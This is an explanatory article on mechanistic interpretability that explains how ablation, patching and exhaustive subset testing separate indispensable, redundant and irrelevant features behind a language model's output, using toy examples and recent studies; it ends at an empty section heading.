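# Indispensable and redundant features behind a model's behaviour

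## What makes a feature indispensable or redundant

A neural network's behaviour rarely depends on a single internal component. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", many components contribute. The model may need some of them, while others can replace one another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains what a network does from its internal computations. Its researchers have to distinguish these two kinds of component before they can say what a component is for or predict the effect of editing it.

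Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In each layer, attention heads carry information between tokens, MLP blocks transform the information at each token, and both add their outputs to a running total. A neuron is a single coordinate inside an MLP block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations whose activity predicts a concept and affects its expression. In practice, researchers use the word for any direction or unit whose activity they take to represent something, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder.

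Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exist because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction from a large dictionary and each zᵢ is the strength of that direction on the present input. Training rewards the SAE for a close match to h and penalises it for using many directions at once, so nearly all the zᵢ are zero on any one input. Each direction, with its strength, is an SAE feature. To remove feature i, a researcher subtracts zᵢdᵢ and lets the rest of the network run on.

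Ablation means removing a component's contribution, which a researcher can do by setting the component to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input. Patching replaces the component's value with its value on a chosen prompt. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Louvre is in", save an activation, and insert it while the model reads a sentence about where the Colosseum is, to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

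Researchers often test neurons by removing a whole group at once. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 0.91. The selected group clearly matters, but the result doesn't establish whether removing only ten or four of its neurons would have been enough, or whether removing four quite different neurons would have had the same effect.

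### Five features, one behaviour

Suppose a researcher has narrowed the search to five features, A to E. These form the candidate pool, and any subset of them is a coalition. The behaviour, say the answer "Rome", occurs if A and at least one of B, C and D are present. E has no effect. A might represent a request for a city, B, C and D might each represent the Colosseum, and E might represent the fact that the text is in English.

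Real experiments work the same way. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses the K most strongly active SAE features at one layer and one token of a prompt as its pool. For each subset it tests, it keeps the contributions of the features in the subset, removes those of the other features in the pool, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and records how the model responds.

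A preserving set is a subset of features that keeps the behaviour when all the other features in the pool are removed. Five features have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and 14 of these preserve the behaviour. Each of the 14 contains A and one of the seven non-empty combinations of B, C and D, with or without E. Most of them include features that could be removed without losing the behaviour. A preserving set is minimal if no smaller subset of it preserves the behaviour. The three minimal preserving sets are {A,B}, {A,C} and {A,D}.

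A breaking set is a subset whose removal, or overwriting, ends the behaviour. The minimal ones are {A} and {B,C,D}.

An indispensable feature belongs to every set of features that preserves the model's behaviour. A redundant feature belongs to some minimal preserving sets but not all, and an irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal preserving set.

| Feature | Behaviour when it alone is missing | Minimal preserving sets containing it | Verdict |
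|---|---|---|---|
| A | gone | {A,B}, {A,C}, {A,D} | indispensable |
| B | intact | {A,B} | redundant |
| C | intact | {A,C} | redundant |
| D | intact | {A,D} | redundant |
| E | intact | none | irrelevant |

A researcher who ablates one feature at a time sees only the second column. That column identifies A as indispensable but doesn't distinguish B, C and D from E, even though the behaviour needs at least one of B, C and D and doesn't need E. Ablating pairs doesn't help. Ablating any of the four pairs that include A ends the behaviour, as ablating A alone does, and ablating any of the other six leaves it intact. The role of B, C and D appears only when all three are ablated together.

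Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why corrupting one component at a time can miss components that matter. If an output needs both of two components (an AND gate), corrupting either one stops the output, so this method finds both. If either component is enough (an OR gate), corrupting just one changes nothing, so the method finds neither. For OR gates, they propose corrupting the whole run and then restoring one component at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

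The five-feature example puts an OR gate inside an AND gate, so the model gives the answer only when A and at least one of B, C and D are present. The remedy of restoring features one at a time therefore fails if we start with all five removed, because no single feature brings the answer back. If we keep A in place and restore the others one at a time, B, C and D each bring the answer back and E does not. Whether a test of one feature is informative thus depends on which other features are present during the test.

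### How preserving and breaking sets fit together

The two lists of minimal sets determine each other, provided that removing more features never restores the behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this condition monotonicity and state it as the equivalent requirement that adding components to a working set never stops it from working.

Every breaking set shares at least one feature with every preserving set. If a breaking set T and a preserving set P had no feature in common, removing T would leave all of P in place, perhaps with some extra features. P alone is enough to keep the behaviour, and by monotonicity adding features to P cannot break it. The behaviour would therefore survive the removal of T, which contradicts T being a breaking set.

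Conversely, any set H that shares a feature with every preserving set is a breaking set. The features left after removing H include none of H's features, so they cannot form a preserving set, and the behaviour ends. By the same argument, any set that shares a feature with every breaking set is a preserving set.

In the example, {A} and {B,C,D} each share a feature with all three of {A,B}, {A,C} and {A,D}. The pair {B,C} shares none with {A,D}, so the behaviour survives its removal. Mathematicians call a set that shares a member with every set in a family a hitting set. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity, a smallest hitting set of all the breaking sets (which they call "blocking-sets") is a smallest preserving set, and vice versa. Finding a smallest hitting set is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers often succeed.

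Monotonicity can fail. The same authors give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs it combines by exclusive-or, an operation in which two equal signals cancel. The first component supplies x₂, the second and third both supply x₁, the fourth and fifth both supply x₁ combined with x₂, and the sixth supplies zero. Everything cancels except x₂, which is the network's output. Removing the second component alone makes the output wrong, because nothing then cancels the third. Removing the third as well makes the output right again. An investigator who ablated only single components would call the second indispensable, even though the first alone computes the whole function.

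A real network could violate monotonicity in a less contrived way, through a component that pushes against the answer. If removing B, C and D loses the answer, removing the opposing component as well may bring it back. "Removing it alone ends the behaviour" and "it belongs to every preserving set" are therefore guaranteed to be equivalent only where monotonicity holds. Where it fails, the second claim still implies the first, but the first doesn't guarantee the second.

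Monotonicity also matters for finding a minimal set. A common search starts with all the components and tries removing each in turn, discarding it if the behaviour survives. Hadad and colleagues show that this search ends in a truly minimal set if monotonicity holds. Otherwise, it can stop at a set from which no single component can be removed but two can be removed together, such as the first three components of the toy network. Yavuz reports having to correct a minimality check with this problem, which at first removed only one neuron at a time. Even a sound search returns only one minimal set when there are several. In the five-feature case, it returns {A,B}, {A,C} or {A,D} depending on the order in which it tries the features, and a reader who sees only the result would think that whichever of B, C or D it contains is indispensable.

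### Indispensable to the behaviour, or to the intervention

People trying to understand a behaviour may call a feature "necessary" if the model needs it to produce the behaviour, while people trying to stop the behaviour may mean that an intervention has to include the feature. These can be different features.

A feature is indispensable to the behaviour if it is in every preserving set. It is indispensable to the intervention if it is in every breaking set, so the behaviour cannot be ended without intervening on it. In the example, A is indispensable to the behaviour. No feature is indispensable to the intervention, because {A} and {B,C,D} are both breaking sets and share no features.

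If A is held fixed, the pool contains only B, C and D. Any one of them preserves the behaviour, so none is indispensable to it. Ending the behaviour requires removing all three, so each is indispensable to the intervention. By the hitting-set argument, a feature is in every breaking set exactly when it can preserve the behaviour alone. A feature that is indispensable in both senses is therefore the entire mechanism within the pool.

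*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same asymmetry for circuits, the subgraphs of a network that researchers propose as explanations of a behaviour. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The reverse is true of the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour. A method that looks for small circuits that reproduce the model's output will therefore tend to drop most of the redundant inputs, and the published diagram will make the mechanism look closer to unique than it is.

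The literature's vocabulary makes it harder to see whether each member of a set is necessary or only the set as a whole. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, which is the definition of a breaking set. A circuit can meet this definition even if some of its members are unnecessary. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the connections inside four models by estimated importance, then removes them cumulatively from the top. Removing the top 20 lowers faithfulness (a score for how much of the behaviour survives) below 0.1 in all four models, and the paper infers a "compact necessary core". The experiment establishes that those 20 connections form a breaking set, and a small one compared with the large circuits that suffice for the task. But cumulative removal can't show whether one of the 20 is indispensable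 and the other 19 irrelevant, or whether several are substitutes for one another.

The meaning of "sufficient" also varies. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models match verbs to subjects, a component counts as necessary if replacing its activation with its average nearly abolishes the preference for the right verb form. It counts as sufficient if swapping in its activation from a sentence with the other grammatical number pulls the prediction towards the other verb form. A component can pass this swap test with the rest of the model intact but still fail to preserve the behaviour when the rest of the pool is removed.

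### Where redundancy comes from

B, C and D are interchangeable in the example by assumption. In a network, the same pattern of sets can arise from surplus, substitution or a dormant backup, and these cases behave differently under further tests.

Seeing the difference requires a graded measure rather than a yes or no. The usual measure is the margin, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the answer under study minus its score for a named alternative. In this example, the answer counts as "Rome" when the margin is above zero, and A stays in place throughout. The numbers below are invented.

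| What the researcher removes | Margin under surplus | Margin under substitution | Margin with dormant backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B, C and D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The answer survives every removal short of all three, in each column. A yes-or-no test would produce identical lists of minimal sets.

Under surplus, each feature independently adds two points, and the total exceeds the threshold, so the model can lose some features without changing its answer. No feature takes over another's function or changes when another is removed, and ablating any one of them noticeably lowers the margin. Yavuz measured a nearly pure case of additive effects in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 chosen neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent, and summing the single-neuron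 effects predicted the effects of subsets almost perfectly (R² of 0.99, slope of 1.00). He also found between 15 and 306 minimal subsets per question that produced at least half of the full group's effect, and in eight of ten questions some of these subsets had no neuron in common. The 27 per cent drop never came close to changing an answer, so these subsets are alternative ways of producing only part of an effect, but they show that many alternatives can exist without special wiring.

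Under substitution, the members do the same work, so their joint effect falls short of the sum. Start with B, C and D all missing, at a margin of −1. Restoring B alone adds six points and restoring C alone adds six, but restoring both still adds six, not twelve. The shortfall is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. (Larger groups call for summaries over many subsets, such as Shapley values and interaction scores.)

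The sign of this interaction depends on which effect one measures. The same features give the opposite result when the effect is damage from removal, because removing B, C or D alone does no damage but removing all three does six units of damage. A group's combined effect falls short of the sum of its members' individual effects when the members are substitutes *for producing that effect*. A shortfall in keeping the answer therefore means that the features can replace one another in the behaviour, while a shortfall in damage means that removing one can substitute for removing another.

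Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer that models gene activity in single cells, and measured the change in downstream features. Ablating two related features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. The combined effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. He interprets this as redundancy, with each feature holding its own copy of the information. But an AND gate would also produce a ratio below 1. For a pair, the ratio would be 0.5, because removing either feature does all the damage. If the features were interchangeable, removing the last one should have a larger effect than removing the first, but he found that a third ablation usually added almost nothing. The measurements show that the damage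 overlaps, but they don't support the further claim that either feature could stand in for the other.

Yavuz also found overlap in the effects of an intervention, though it was milder, when overwriting neurons in three small language models to change their answers to two-step riddles. Overwriting a subset of neurons together had roughly 0.78 to 0.83 times the summed effects of overwriting each one alone.

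A dormant backup contributes little in the intact model but becomes important once something else is removed. In the table's last column, B supplies everything at first. When B is removed, C switches on, then D, and each makes up part of the loss, as backup attention heads do in the language model GPT-2. B looks weaker than it is, because removing it loses two points instead of the six it would lose without the backups, and C and D look irrelevant. This differs from substitution because C's own contribution changes when B is removed, so a researcher has to look at C's output before and after the removal as well as at the final answer.

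Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the same distinction with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks strike at the same time, and either alone would have shattered the bottle, philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle had hers missed, they call it preemption. Backup components in a model are a case of preemption. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to uncover because one can ablate the components already found and see what becomes active, whereas with overdetermination there is no obvious place to start.

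In 2024, Mueller wrote that no one had yet shown overdetermination in a large language model, and suspected that most apparent cases were additive. Newer evidence leans the other way but doesn't settle how common overdetermination is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for small sets of components that carry a single prediction. On half the predictions where its repair procedure succeeded, the model had more than one set that could carry the answer alone. This shows redundancy among sets of components, but surplus would produce it as readily as substitution.

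### What every verdict depends on

Whether a feature is indispensable or redundant depends on the pool of candidate features, the removal method, the threshold and the set of inputs. Changing any of these can reverse the classification.

Whether a feature is classed as indispensable depends partly on which features are in the pool and what happens to those outside it. If the researcher overlooks C and D and they keep running outside the pool, removing B never matters, and B looks irrelevant. If the set-up instead removes everything outside the pool, B is the only partner left for A and becomes indispensable, even though the network is the same. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, the remainder of the activation stays in place, so a substitute outside the top K features can hide the importance of a feature inside it.

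The kind of removal can matter just as much. When Yavuz set the 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, the model's margin fell by 27 per cent, but it barely changed when he gave them the values they take on other capital-city questions. Their activity hardly varies from question to question, so the model relies on a steady signal that appears to carry nothing about Paris in particular. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that matched prompts can also miss components. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss any component that registers "political leader", even if the model depends on it, because its value is the same in both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zeros with averages over six tasks and found that the drops in accuracy largely agreed. Its score for how necessary a circuit is was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with averages for one discovery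 method, and 0.11 and 0.14 for another. This doesn't show that zeros would also agree with values from closely matched questions, and for those 12 neurons they did not.

The table's surplus column shows the threshold's effect most clearly. With a threshold of zero, any one of B, C and D is enough. At 2, the model needs two of them, so the minimal breaking sets become {A}, {B,C}, {B,D} and {C,D}. At 4, all three are indispensable. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, so in practice researchers have to choose a threshold by deciding whether that counts as preserving the behaviour.

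Whether two features look redundant depends on the prompts, because they can respond alike on one set and differently on another. Mueller imagines one neuron that responds to geographical terms and one that responds to political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions about countries, the two neurons would look like perfect substitutes, but a set that included rivers and parliaments would show the difference. The narrowest case is a single token. The sets in *Through the Looking Glass*, often of six to eight components, are what the model needs for one prediction in one place, and it may need other components for the next word.

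## Setting up the test: the behaviour, the candidates and the way of removing them

Before ablating anything, a researcher has to decide how to measure the behaviour, which features to test and what to replace them with. A poor choice on any of these can make a needed feature look dispensable, or the reverse.

### Measuring the behaviour

When the behaviour is a single word, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the margin between the raw scores. These scores are roughly linear in the running total of the components' outputs, so a component that adds two points to the margin does so more or less regardless of what the others add. The same two points can change the probability by very different amounts. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, raising Rome's margin over Paris from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Rome" from 27 to 73 per cent, but raising the margin from 5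 to 7 only raises the probability from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent.

This can produce false signs of redundancy. In the earlier example of surplus, removing B, C and D one after another lowers the margin by 2 each time, from 5 to 3, 1 and −1, but the probability falls by 4, 22 and then 46 percentage points. Measured by probability, the later removals look far more damaging than the first, as they would if the features could substitute for one another, even though these three don't interact.

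The choice of measure also changes where in the model a behaviour seems to be located. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name accounted for clearly more of the effect when they measured it by probability than when they used the margin.

The margin has weaknesses too. It compares only two answers, so it can stay positive while the model switches to a third. It can also fall either because the right answer's score dropped or because the alternative's rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two scores separately. They advise against yes-or-no measures such as accuracy during the search for components. When many components contribute, such a measure can attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to push the result past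 the threshold. Accuracy is suitable for checking a finished hypothesis. A yes-or-no measure is also hard to avoid when the behaviour is a refusal or some other property of a whole reply, because a person or a second model usually has to label the replies.

Even a graded measure needs a threshold before anyone can call a feature indispensable, and the threshold is best fixed in advance. In his experiment on capital cities, Yavuz first counted a subset of neurons as effective if removing it cut the model's margin by at least half. He measured all 4,096 subsets of his 12 neurons and none met that threshold, so by this standard they contain no breaking set. He reported this and, before collecting more data, switched to thresholds of 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the whole group's effect. These compare each subset's effect with the group's rather than with the model's margin, so the full group passes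 by definition, even though removing it did not halve the margin.

### Choosing the candidates

Even a language model with three billion parameters has over 200,000 MLP neurons, so researchers rank the features and test only the top of the list. Ranking by activation size takes the least compute, and *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* uses it to pick 16 SAE features per prompt. This ranking doesn't account for what happens downstream, so it leaves out any weakly active feature that has a large effect.

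A gradient estimate takes the downstream computation into account. If a feature has activation a and the researcher plans to replace it with a′, the predicted loss of margin m is

(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

which is the size of the change times the margin's sensitivity to it. For removal, a′ is zero. One backward pass through the network yields the sensitivities for every feature at once. Measuring each feature's effect directly is more accurate but takes a separate run per feature.

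Many researchers instead choose SAE features by how their activations vary with the behaviour across ordinary prompts, for instance by correlation or by fitting a linear probe (here, a regression of the model's output on the feature's activation). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well such evidence predicts the effects of interventions. In GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers, they zeroed one feature at a time and recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

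The probe did worse than chance on that measure, mostly because it often predicted no change. It used only a feature's activation at the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was active only earlier, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a miss. This problem almost disappeared when they fitted probes to the feature's average activation over the whole prompt. The probes' estimates were still roughly 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient's, and differed from them in direction for 16 to 54 per cent of features.

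They also prove that better statistics on the same prompts wouldn't solve the problem in general. Prompts only show how the output responds along the directions in which activations vary, and an intervention usually pushes in some other direction. In their data, a median of more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a steering edit lay outside the span of the observed differences. That figure is partly due to sample size, since they compared at most 11 prompts at a time in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But the proof holds for any amount of data, as long as the edit goes outside the directions in which the activations vary.

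One example, chosen afterwards, uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical discovery method called FDFI ranked one feature first among 39, yet zeroing it moved the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size, so that feature had been working against the answer. The gradient closely predicted both results. Ranking features by the size of their effect and ignoring the sign will therefore fill the pool with features that lower the answer's probability as well as features that raise it, and the ones that lower it are those that can make monotonicity fail.

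Gradient rankings also did better at choosing whole sets. Guo and colleagues used each of six rules to pick up to ten features per task, then zeroed each set on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. They beat FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but their average advantage over FDFI was not distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the choice of tasks.

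Estimates can be accurate for single features but wrong for a set of them. When the same model completed a sentence about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradients predicted that zeroing either of two ten-feature sets would make "Italian" more likely. Zeroing either set made it less likely, even though the predictions for the two single features tested on that prompt were close.

For a study of redundancy, the more serious problem is that rankings by effect can discard the redundant features. If B, C and D can fully substitute for one another, removing any one of them changes nothing. The gradient will also be near zero if the margin is flat around their current activations. Both methods would then drop all three before the test begins. Yavuz acknowledges that his selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination. Adding some features chosen by activation size takes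 little compute and partly fixes this, because that ranking misses different features.

The gradient methods also give different results from one another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two of them, one that averages the gradient along a path between two inputs and one that replaces it with a signal designed to conserve credit from layer to layer. Their scores for attention heads and MLP blocks correlated at only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the path-averaging method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the ranking method would therefore change the pool of candidates more than keeping the method and changing the task.

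The best way to rank the candidates may also depend on how they will be removed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a comparison of ranking methods, found that some gradient-based methods did well when the researchers swapped in values from another input but much worse when they used zeros instead. It also introduces a learned ranking that performed well with both kinds of removal.

### Choosing what to put in a feature's place

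An activation is the sum of μ, its average over a set of reference prompts, and δ, its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Common removal methods differ in which part they remove.

| Replacement | New value | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | the average and the deviation both go |
| average | μ | the deviation goes, the average stays |
| value from another prompt | μ + δ′ | another prompt's deviation replaces this one's |
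| value from a chosen prompt (patching) | μ + δ* | only what differs between the two prompts |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why it chose zeros over average values. In its early trials, average values often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the test is complete removal.

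Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with their averages have similar effects when the averages are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most responsive to grammar in seven families of model. In five of them, average activations were tiny and the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The two methods can also have similar effects for particular components. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with averages.

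Patching allows the most specific tests, because the source prompt determines what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give three source prompts for "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Louvre prompt shows where the model handles the landmark, patching from an Italian translation shows where it represents the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows where it selects which fact to recall. They suggest using closely matched prompts to search for components, and a wide variety to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

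However, a patch inserts information as well as removing it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sets of replacement values for the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Values from prompts with a different answer lowered accuracy more than zeros or averages did. The paper's explanation is that these values push the model towards the wrong answer. Such a drop shows that the neurons can change the answer, but not that the model would fail without them.

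### Removing SAE features without removing the error

SAE features need one more precaution, because an SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. The full activation is

h = Σ zᵢdᵢ + e

where e is the reconstruction error, the part that the features don't capture. An obvious way to remove a feature is to set its zᵢ to zero and give the model the sum of the rest. That also deletes e. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the intact margin is 5, that the complete reconstruction gives 4, and that the reconstruction without feature B gives 3.5. Comparing 3.5 with 5 blames B for a loss of 1.5 points, when removing B accounts for 0.5.

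The solution is to subtract only the unwanted contributions from the original activation. To keep a subset S of the candidate pool, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* uses

h(S) = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the pool's features that are not in S. The error stays in place for every subset. When S is the whole pool, the formula returns h exactly, so the test starts from the real model.

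Keeping e also has a drawback. If the error contains some of the same information as B, it can substitute for B from outside the pool and make B look redundant.

### Random and content-matched controls

The effect of removing neurons can depend heavily on what replaces their values. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons reduced Qwen3-0.6B's margin by 27 per cent, but giving them values from other questions barely reduced it. Each of the ten questions had two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and the margin was the right letter's score minus the other's. To choose the 12 candidates, Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two layers, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. He took the six with the largest measured effects, then added the next six by gradient estimate so that neurons with weak effects of their own could be included.

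By the usual standards, the group looked like part of the mechanism for answering. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and the chosen neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Rewording the questions barely changed the ranking of subsets of these neurons by strength of effect, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

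Swapping in the neurons' values from a question with the same correct letter didn't change the margin, and using values from a question with a different correct letter raised it by 1 per cent. The neurons therefore showed no sign of carrying either the city or the letter. Their activations were typically 2.53 in size and differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12, so swapping changed only the small part that varies between questions, whereas zeroing removed the whole signal.

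A constant signal cannot by itself favour A on one question and B on the next. It presumably strengthens a preference that comes from other components, though the experiment didn't trace how.

A random control rules out the possibility that removing any 12 neurons would do the same damage, but it can't show whether the chosen neurons carry information about the question. A content-matched control tests this by keeping the neurons at a normal level of activity and changing only which question their values come from. The success on new questions doesn't help determine whether the neurons carry this information, because a signal that is the same for every question would have the same effect on all of them.

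The swap also has limits, because it couldn't detect information shared by all the questions, which were about capitals and had two options. It would miss the fact that the answer should be a letter, for example. Swapping in values from a different kind of question would test for that. The swap doesn't always give a null result. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step riddles, values from other riddles could do about as much damage as zeros.

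Another useful control is to remove a group that matters for some other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But with one discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits, and with the other method the difference was 5.4 points. Many of these components seem to be necessary for the model to do almost anything. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

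### What removing a group together leaves open

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from its prompt. In one task, the prompt links trigger words to labels (such as "produce" and "smell" to "find"), and the model must then give the label for a set of triggers mixed in with other words. To exclude features that respond only to particular words or labels, the researchers looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90 per cent of examples, consistently across different sets of rules. One SAE had nine such features.

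They kept only examples the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the nine features at the last token, with the reconstruction error left in place, cut it to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine random features left it at 93.6 per cent on average over 20 draws, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The random features matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active. This matching matters because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any one prompt, and removing an inactive feature has no effect.

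The pattern held in all 12 combinations of three SAEs and four tasks, but the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. On the trigger-word task, removing 25 features of a different SAE at the same layer lowered accuracy only to 76.5 per cent.

The selected features clearly matter, but they could still resemble Yavuz's neurons. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt may not carry the rule, but only supply a steady signal that the model depends on. Replacing the nine features' values with those from prompts with other rules would help distinguish these two roles.

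The result also doesn't show which of the nine features the model needs. The experiment compares only two of their 512 subsets, keeping all nine or none. One feature might be indispensable and the other eight irrelevant, all nine might be substitutes, or each might add a little to the margin. The averages could also hide differences between prompts, with one feature indispensable for some examples and another for the rest. Hoang and colleagues say that their results don't imply that every selected feature is individually necessary.

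Removing each feature alone and then keeping each one alone would take 18 more measurements and distinguish the first two possibilities. Identifying mixed cases, such as one indispensable feature alongside several interchangeable ones, requires testing combinations of intermediate size.

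## Testing every subset of a small group

A researcher can test every subset of a group as small as the nine features that Hoang and colleagues removed to find which features are necessary for the behaviour. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the pool of n candidates, the replacement values and the threshold.
2. Intervene on each of the 2ⁿ subsets in turn, leave the rest of the pool alone, and record the margin.
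3. Mark the breaking sets.
4. Go through the breaking sets from smallest to largest, keeping each one that contains none of those already kept. The kept sets are the minimal ones.
5. Look for features that belong to every minimal set, and for pairs of minimal sets with no feature in common.

It is enough to look at the minimal breaking sets, because every breaking set contains one. A feature in all the minimal sets is therefore in all the breaking sets, and if two breaking sets share no feature, the minimal sets inside them share none either. The same measurements also give the preserving sets, because whenever the behaviour persists after an intervention on a subset, the features outside that subset form a preserving set.

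The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and each subset needs its own run on every prompt. Six features have 64 subsets, 12 have 4,096 and 20 have more than a million. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took 33.6 million interventions for each of six models.

### Four kinds of minimal set

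Researchers use "minimal" in several senses, some much weaker than others. Hadad and colleagues define four of them for preserving sets. The same definitions apply to breaking sets if you swap "ends" and "keeps". The examples come from their exclusive-or network, which has six components and whose correct output is x₂. The first component supplies x₂, the second and third supply x₁, the fourth and fifth supply x₁ combined with x₂, and the sixth supplies zero.

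| Kind of preserving set | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its members ends the behaviour | all six components |
| locally minimal | removing any single member ends the behaviour | first, second and third |
| subset-minimal | no smaller subset of it keeps the behaviour | second and fourth |
| cardinally minimal | no preserving set anywhere has fewer members | first |

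A quasi-minimal set can include components that do nothing, such as the sixth, but it is quick to find. A binary search finds one in a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, whereas finding a locally minimal set can take a number that grows with the square of the size. A complete table of subsets gives all four kinds without running the model again.

Whether a feature is indispensable or redundant depends on the subset-minimal sets. The toy network has five such sets: the first component alone, and the four pairs that combine the second or third component with the fourth or fifth. No component belongs to every set, so none is indispensable. Yet removing any one of the first five components from the intact network makes the output wrong, so single removals would wrongly suggest that all five components are indispensable.

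Ordinary network arithmetic can cause the same error. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, three hidden units each output x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third. Removing any one unit changes the result, so a search that removes one unit at a time keeps all three, even though the first two cancel and could be removed together.

Yavuz's first check for minimality, which he later corrected, established only that a set was locally minimal. The mistake would have been harmless if the neurons' effects had been additive. Suppose a set counts as breaking when its summed effect exceeds a threshold, and removing any one member brings the sum to or below the threshold. Every member must then have a positive effect, so removing several lowers the sum further, and no smaller subset can exceed the threshold.

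The one-at-a-time check can fail if the members interact. For example, overwriting neuron 1 alone might change the answer, overwriting neuron 2 or neuron 3 as well might undo the change, and overwriting all three might bring it back. The set {1,2,3} would then pass the check even though overwriting neuron 1 is enough to change the answer. The check can also fail without interactions if the test is whether the output stays close to the original, because effects in opposite directions can then cancel, as they do with the three hidden units.

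### Turning Scar into Simba

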